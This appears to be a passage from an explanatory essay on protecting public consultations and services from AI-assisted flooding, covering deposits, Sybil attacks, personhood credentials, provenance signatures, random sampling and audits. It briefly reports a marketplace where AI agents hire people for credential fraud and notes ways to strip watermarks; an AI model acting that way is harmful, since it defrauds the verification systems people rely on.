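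Loder and colleagues found that deposits can do better than a perfect filter, which blocks every message the recipient would rather not read. Suppose a message is worth 50 cents to its sender, but reading it leaves the recipient 10 cents worse off. The filter would block it, but if the recipient asks for a 20-cent deposit and keeps it, both gain.

However, recipients can set the deposit too high. Suppose messages are worth between nothing and \$1 to their senders, with every value equally likely, and reading one costs the recipient, on average, 20 cents more than it is worth to her. If she always keeps the deposit, the paper's formulas give a best deposit of 20 cents for everyone together and 60 cents for her. At 60 cents, half of the messages worth sending never arrive. Loder and colleagues suggest that recipients might return deposits to build a good reputation, but an agency that doesn't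 want to hear from its critics would have no reason to do so.

Somebody also has to judge each message. Suppose the agency takes a \$5 deposit with every response, checks 20 responses at random and keeps the deposit only when a response is proven fake. It would catch about 18 of the 9,000 random responses, so the flooder would lose \$90. A flooder with 201 responses for the wrong option would lose about \$17, much less than under the one-dollar fee. The larger flood would at least tie up \$45,000 until the agency returned the deposits. The agency could also keep every deposit from an account that had paid for a proven fake, but that would give the flooder a reason to spread its payments across many accounts.

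*Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam* (Lim, 2008) raises the problem of hijacked computers here too, since their owners could lose deposits on messages they never sent.

*Creating a Cost to Spread Misinformation on Social Media* (Margolin and Wang, 2025) proposes that, to make a post eligible to spread widely, a user must vouch for its truth and accept some liability for the harm it causes. Users could still post to small audiences as before. The proposal, which the paper does not test, is meant to discourage people from posting hundreds of versions of a message to find one that goes viral. It would do less against a flooder who fills a local forum with posts that each reach a few people. Holding a user liable also requires someone to find the person behind the account.

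### Why one person can pass for many

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur proved that people who know one another only through messages can't reliably tell whether two names belong to the same person without an authority they all trust, except under conditions he considered unrealistic in a large network.

One possible defence is to give each name a task that uses up a computer's capacity, such as a hard puzzle with a short deadline. But someone with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as 100 people. If the names get their tasks at different times, even a weak computer can complete them one after another under any number of names.

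Letting accepted members vouch for new ones has a similar weakness. If ten members are enough to vouch for a newcomer, a flooder who gets ten names accepted can admit any number of others. The tests work only if all participants have nearly equal resources and all test each other at the same time.

The agency is in a better position because governments already keep identity records. It could ask for a passport number with each response, but that would discourage people who want to criticise their employer or a neighbour's building plans.

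### Proving personhood without giving a name

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to get the benefit of an identity check without revealing anyone's identity. A person enrols with an issuer, such as a government office, which might inspect a passport. The issuer checks that it hasn't already given this person a credential, then puts one on their phone.

When the person responds to the consultation, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the agency that the phone holds a valid credential without revealing which one. It also sends a pseudonym. A second response would carry the same pseudonym, so the agency could reject it. The phone would use a different pseudonym on another website, and even if the websites and the issuer compared records, they couldn't use the credential to link the person's activities.

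Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single organisation controls who can take part, but this lets one person hold several credentials. If the agency accepts five issuers, a flooder with 50 helpers can send 250 responses, enough to reverse the count about 95% of the time, while most honest people would probably respond only once. If those 250 responses were random, they would have almost no effect. Without AI agents or scripts to multiply their responses, 50 helpers could not produce the 9,000 that make a small sample worthless.

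A credential doesn't show who wrote a response. Its holder may have given the credential to an AI agent, or may have sincerely sent a text supplied by a company, as some Dutch smokers did with Philip Morris's tool.

### Credentials for rent

People can also lend or sell their credentials. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that the guarantees of such systems hold only to the extent that people can't. Idena, an early system, asked people to prove they were human by all taking tests at the same time. Some participants then let organisers use their accounts for little or no payment. By May 2022, 23 organisers controlled roughly 40% or more of the accounts, according to research by Puja Ohlhaver and colleagues cited in Porcelli's *Clear Human Web* (2026).

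Porcelli also cites a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks that include credential fraud, at a median of \$25. If a credential rented for that much, 201 would cost about \$5,000 and 9,000 would cost \$225,000. That price would be a much bigger obstacle than a one-dollar fee, and honest people would pay nothing. The real price could be far lower, though, because someone lending a credential for one comment on a road scheme has little to lose.

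Frequently checking that a credential's original holder is still using it would make it harder to rent out, but would intrude more on privacy. World, a company that verifies people by scanning their irises, has drafted a system that would match users' faces on a remote server. According to *BioBind* (2026), the matching software is closed to outsiders and handles the raw face images inside a protected part of the server.

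### How far personhood checks had spread by late 2026

World says it has verified about 18 million people, roughly 0.2% of the world's population. A consultation that accepted only World's credential would exclude almost everyone. Browser developers have announced a scheme called PACT, which lets people prove anonymously that they have something scarce, such as a subscription or a phone number. Porcelli objects that a flooder can buy these at the same price as anyone else.

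The European Union has the most ambitious plan, which requires every member state to offer its residents a free digital identity wallet by the end of December 2026. Porcelli designed a way to use these wallets without identifying people to websites. The wallet shows its owner's official identity record to one registered issuer. The issuer signs a limited batch of tokens without seeing them, so it can't recognise a token when the owner later uses it on a website.

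Today's wallets don't fully support this design. A user can delete the pseudonym that the issuer knows and create another, so the issuer can't tell when the same person comes back for more tokens. A token would therefore show the agency that a real person was behind a response, but not that the person had responded only once. Porcelli says comments and votes would need a pseudonym for each site, which the wallets can't yet provide in the right form.

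People without an eligible identity record or a suitable phone could not get tokens. A government that ran the issuer would learn who holds tokens, though not which websites they visit. It could stop someone from getting new tokens by revoking their identity record. That is a serious risk where the government itself is doing the flooding.

### What a signed photograph proves

Provenance tools record where a file came from. The main standard, Content Credentials, comes from a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and Google. A camera that supports it calculates a digital fingerprint of each picture, adds details such as the time and the device, and signs the record with a secret key. Editing programs can add signed entries about their changes, and AI image generators can record that they made a picture. Anyone can check whether the file has changed since the last signature.

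Such a record could have helped after the attack on the school in Minab, when Grok misidentified a genuine photograph as an old one. It would have shown when a camera took the picture, but not whether the caption was true. Cameras can also sign misleading pictures, such as a photograph of a staged scene or of a screen. In 2025 a photographer found a way to make a Nikon camera sign a picture it had not taken, and Nikon suspended its signing service.

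A flooder can sign its fakes too, so readers need a list of signers they trust. If anyone can join the list, a flooder can join it a thousand times. If the list contains only established news organisations and camera makers, readers can easily set aside a random flood from unknown sources, but they can just as easily set aside real photos from a witness whose phone is too old to sign them.

A missing signature is very weak evidence that a picture is fake. If a tenth of genuine pictures carry a valid signature and no fakes do, a reader who was 50% sure that a picture was genuine should still be 47% sure after learning that it is unsigned. Leica sold the first camera with built-in Content Credentials in 2023, and Google's Pixel 10 phones have added them to photos since 2025, but most cameras in use don't add them.

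Many websites also delete provenance records when people upload files. In October 2025, Washington Post journalists uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video wasn't real, and they had to open its description to see that sign. California passed a law that year requiring large platforms to start showing users provenance records in 2027.

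Watermarks, which embed a hidden signal in AI-generated content, have similar limits. Adler and colleagues note that people can alter the content to mask the signal and can remove the watermarking step from some openly available models. Fake accounts can also promote posts that real people wrote, which leaves no AI-generated content to detect. Provenance would help the agency's consultation even less, because sincere respondents also use AI to write, and a signature on typed text shows only who signed it.

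### Choosing people at random

The agency can avoid unlimited volume by choosing its respondents. Suppose it draws 200 names at random from a town's 50,000 adults, and all of them answer. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 99.8% of the time. A flooder can send a million unsolicited responses without changing who is in the sample. To cancel the honest respondents' expected lead, it would need to control about a sixth of the people drawn. Since it doesn't know whom the agency will choose, it would have to influence more than 8,000 people across the town.

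Low response rates weaken this protection. If only one person in ten answers, the agency has to invite 2,000 people to hear from 200. That leaves 1,800 unused invitations, and a flooder who buys 40 of them can cancel the honest lead. Following up repeatedly with a small sample is therefore safer than sending out many more invitations. It also makes it less likely that the people who answer differ from those who don't.

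The selection has to be honest. In 2018 Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, a body of randomly chosen members of the public, removed seven replacement members because a recruiter had found them through personal contacts. The Assembly had no sign that anyone was trying to influence the outcome, but a flooder could exploit the same weakness.

A random sample also misses people with rare knowledge. The engineer who knows about the ambulance route has only a 0.4% chance of being among the 200. The agency could leave an open channel for evidence and use the invited sample to measure opinion. When Ireland's Assembly considered abortion, it similarly took about 13,000 written submissions, but its members decided what to recommend. A flooder could still bury the engineer's letter in the open channel but could not outvote the sample.

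### Auditing what arrives

The agency can instead leave the consultation open to everyone and check a random sample of the responses to estimate what share are honest. The precision of that estimate depends almost entirely on how many responses it checks. If 2 of 20 checked responses are honest, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. If 20 of 200 are honest, the range narrows to between 6% and 15%. These ranges are practically the same whether the agency receives 10,000 responses or ten million.

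Even a small audit can protect against a one-sided flood. When 201 fakes join the 1,000 honest responses, a random sample of 20 has a 97% chance of including at least one fake. About 17 of the 20 will be honest, and their majority will be right 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for the full count.

Volume still matters if the agency wants to know what honest people think. To find 50 honest responses, it would have to check about 500 if 10% were honest, but about 50,000 if only 0.1% were. An audit can reveal a random flood of any size, but it can't always recover the honest answers. A flooder who wants delay may welcome an audit that persuades the agency to start again. The agency could prevent that delay by announcing in advance that it will rely on an invited sample if the honest share is too low.

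### What governments have tried

Most overloaded public services, like the German courts, can't choose whom to hear from. Schmitz and colleagues used their 84 cases and earlier surges in demand to group the ways governments can respond. Governments can discourage requests or increase the number they can handle.

| Response | Example | Cases in the dataset | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add friction, such as fees or limits on requests | Japan blocked comments from some internet addresses | 14 | Puts off people who are entitled to the service |
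| Reduce what people can gain | Narrower eligibility, or fines for failed applications | No count given | Usually needs a political decision |
| Redesign the service | South Korea added a way to verify court case numbers | 13, all small changes | Larger changes can take years |
| Use AI to process requests | Brazil improved its detection of fake medical certificates | 21 | Laws often restrict automated decisions |

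Adding friction, such as fees or compulsory appointments, is the fastest response, because an agency that already takes payments can raise a fee almost at once. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests after officials blamed AI for a surge. But these measures most burden people who are poor or less comfortable with technology, and charging for a welfare application is illegal in many countries. Schmitz and colleagues warn that friction may not deter hostile senders, who may have more money and patience than ordinary applicants.

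Reducing the possible gain deters only people who want what the service offers. Someone who wanted to waste the curl developers' time, for example, would have lost nothing when the rewards ended.

Added capacity doesn't shut anyone out, but governments rarely have time to build it once a surge has begun. Schmitz and colleagues therefore recommend that governments identify vulnerable services now, connect them to digital identity systems and work out which responses are legal. More than 100 jurisdictions already have some form of digital identity, which would let a service limit how many claims each person makes. That wouldn't stop the 4,000-page letters that reach German courts. A page limit might help, if judges could make exceptions for people whose evidence doesn't fit.
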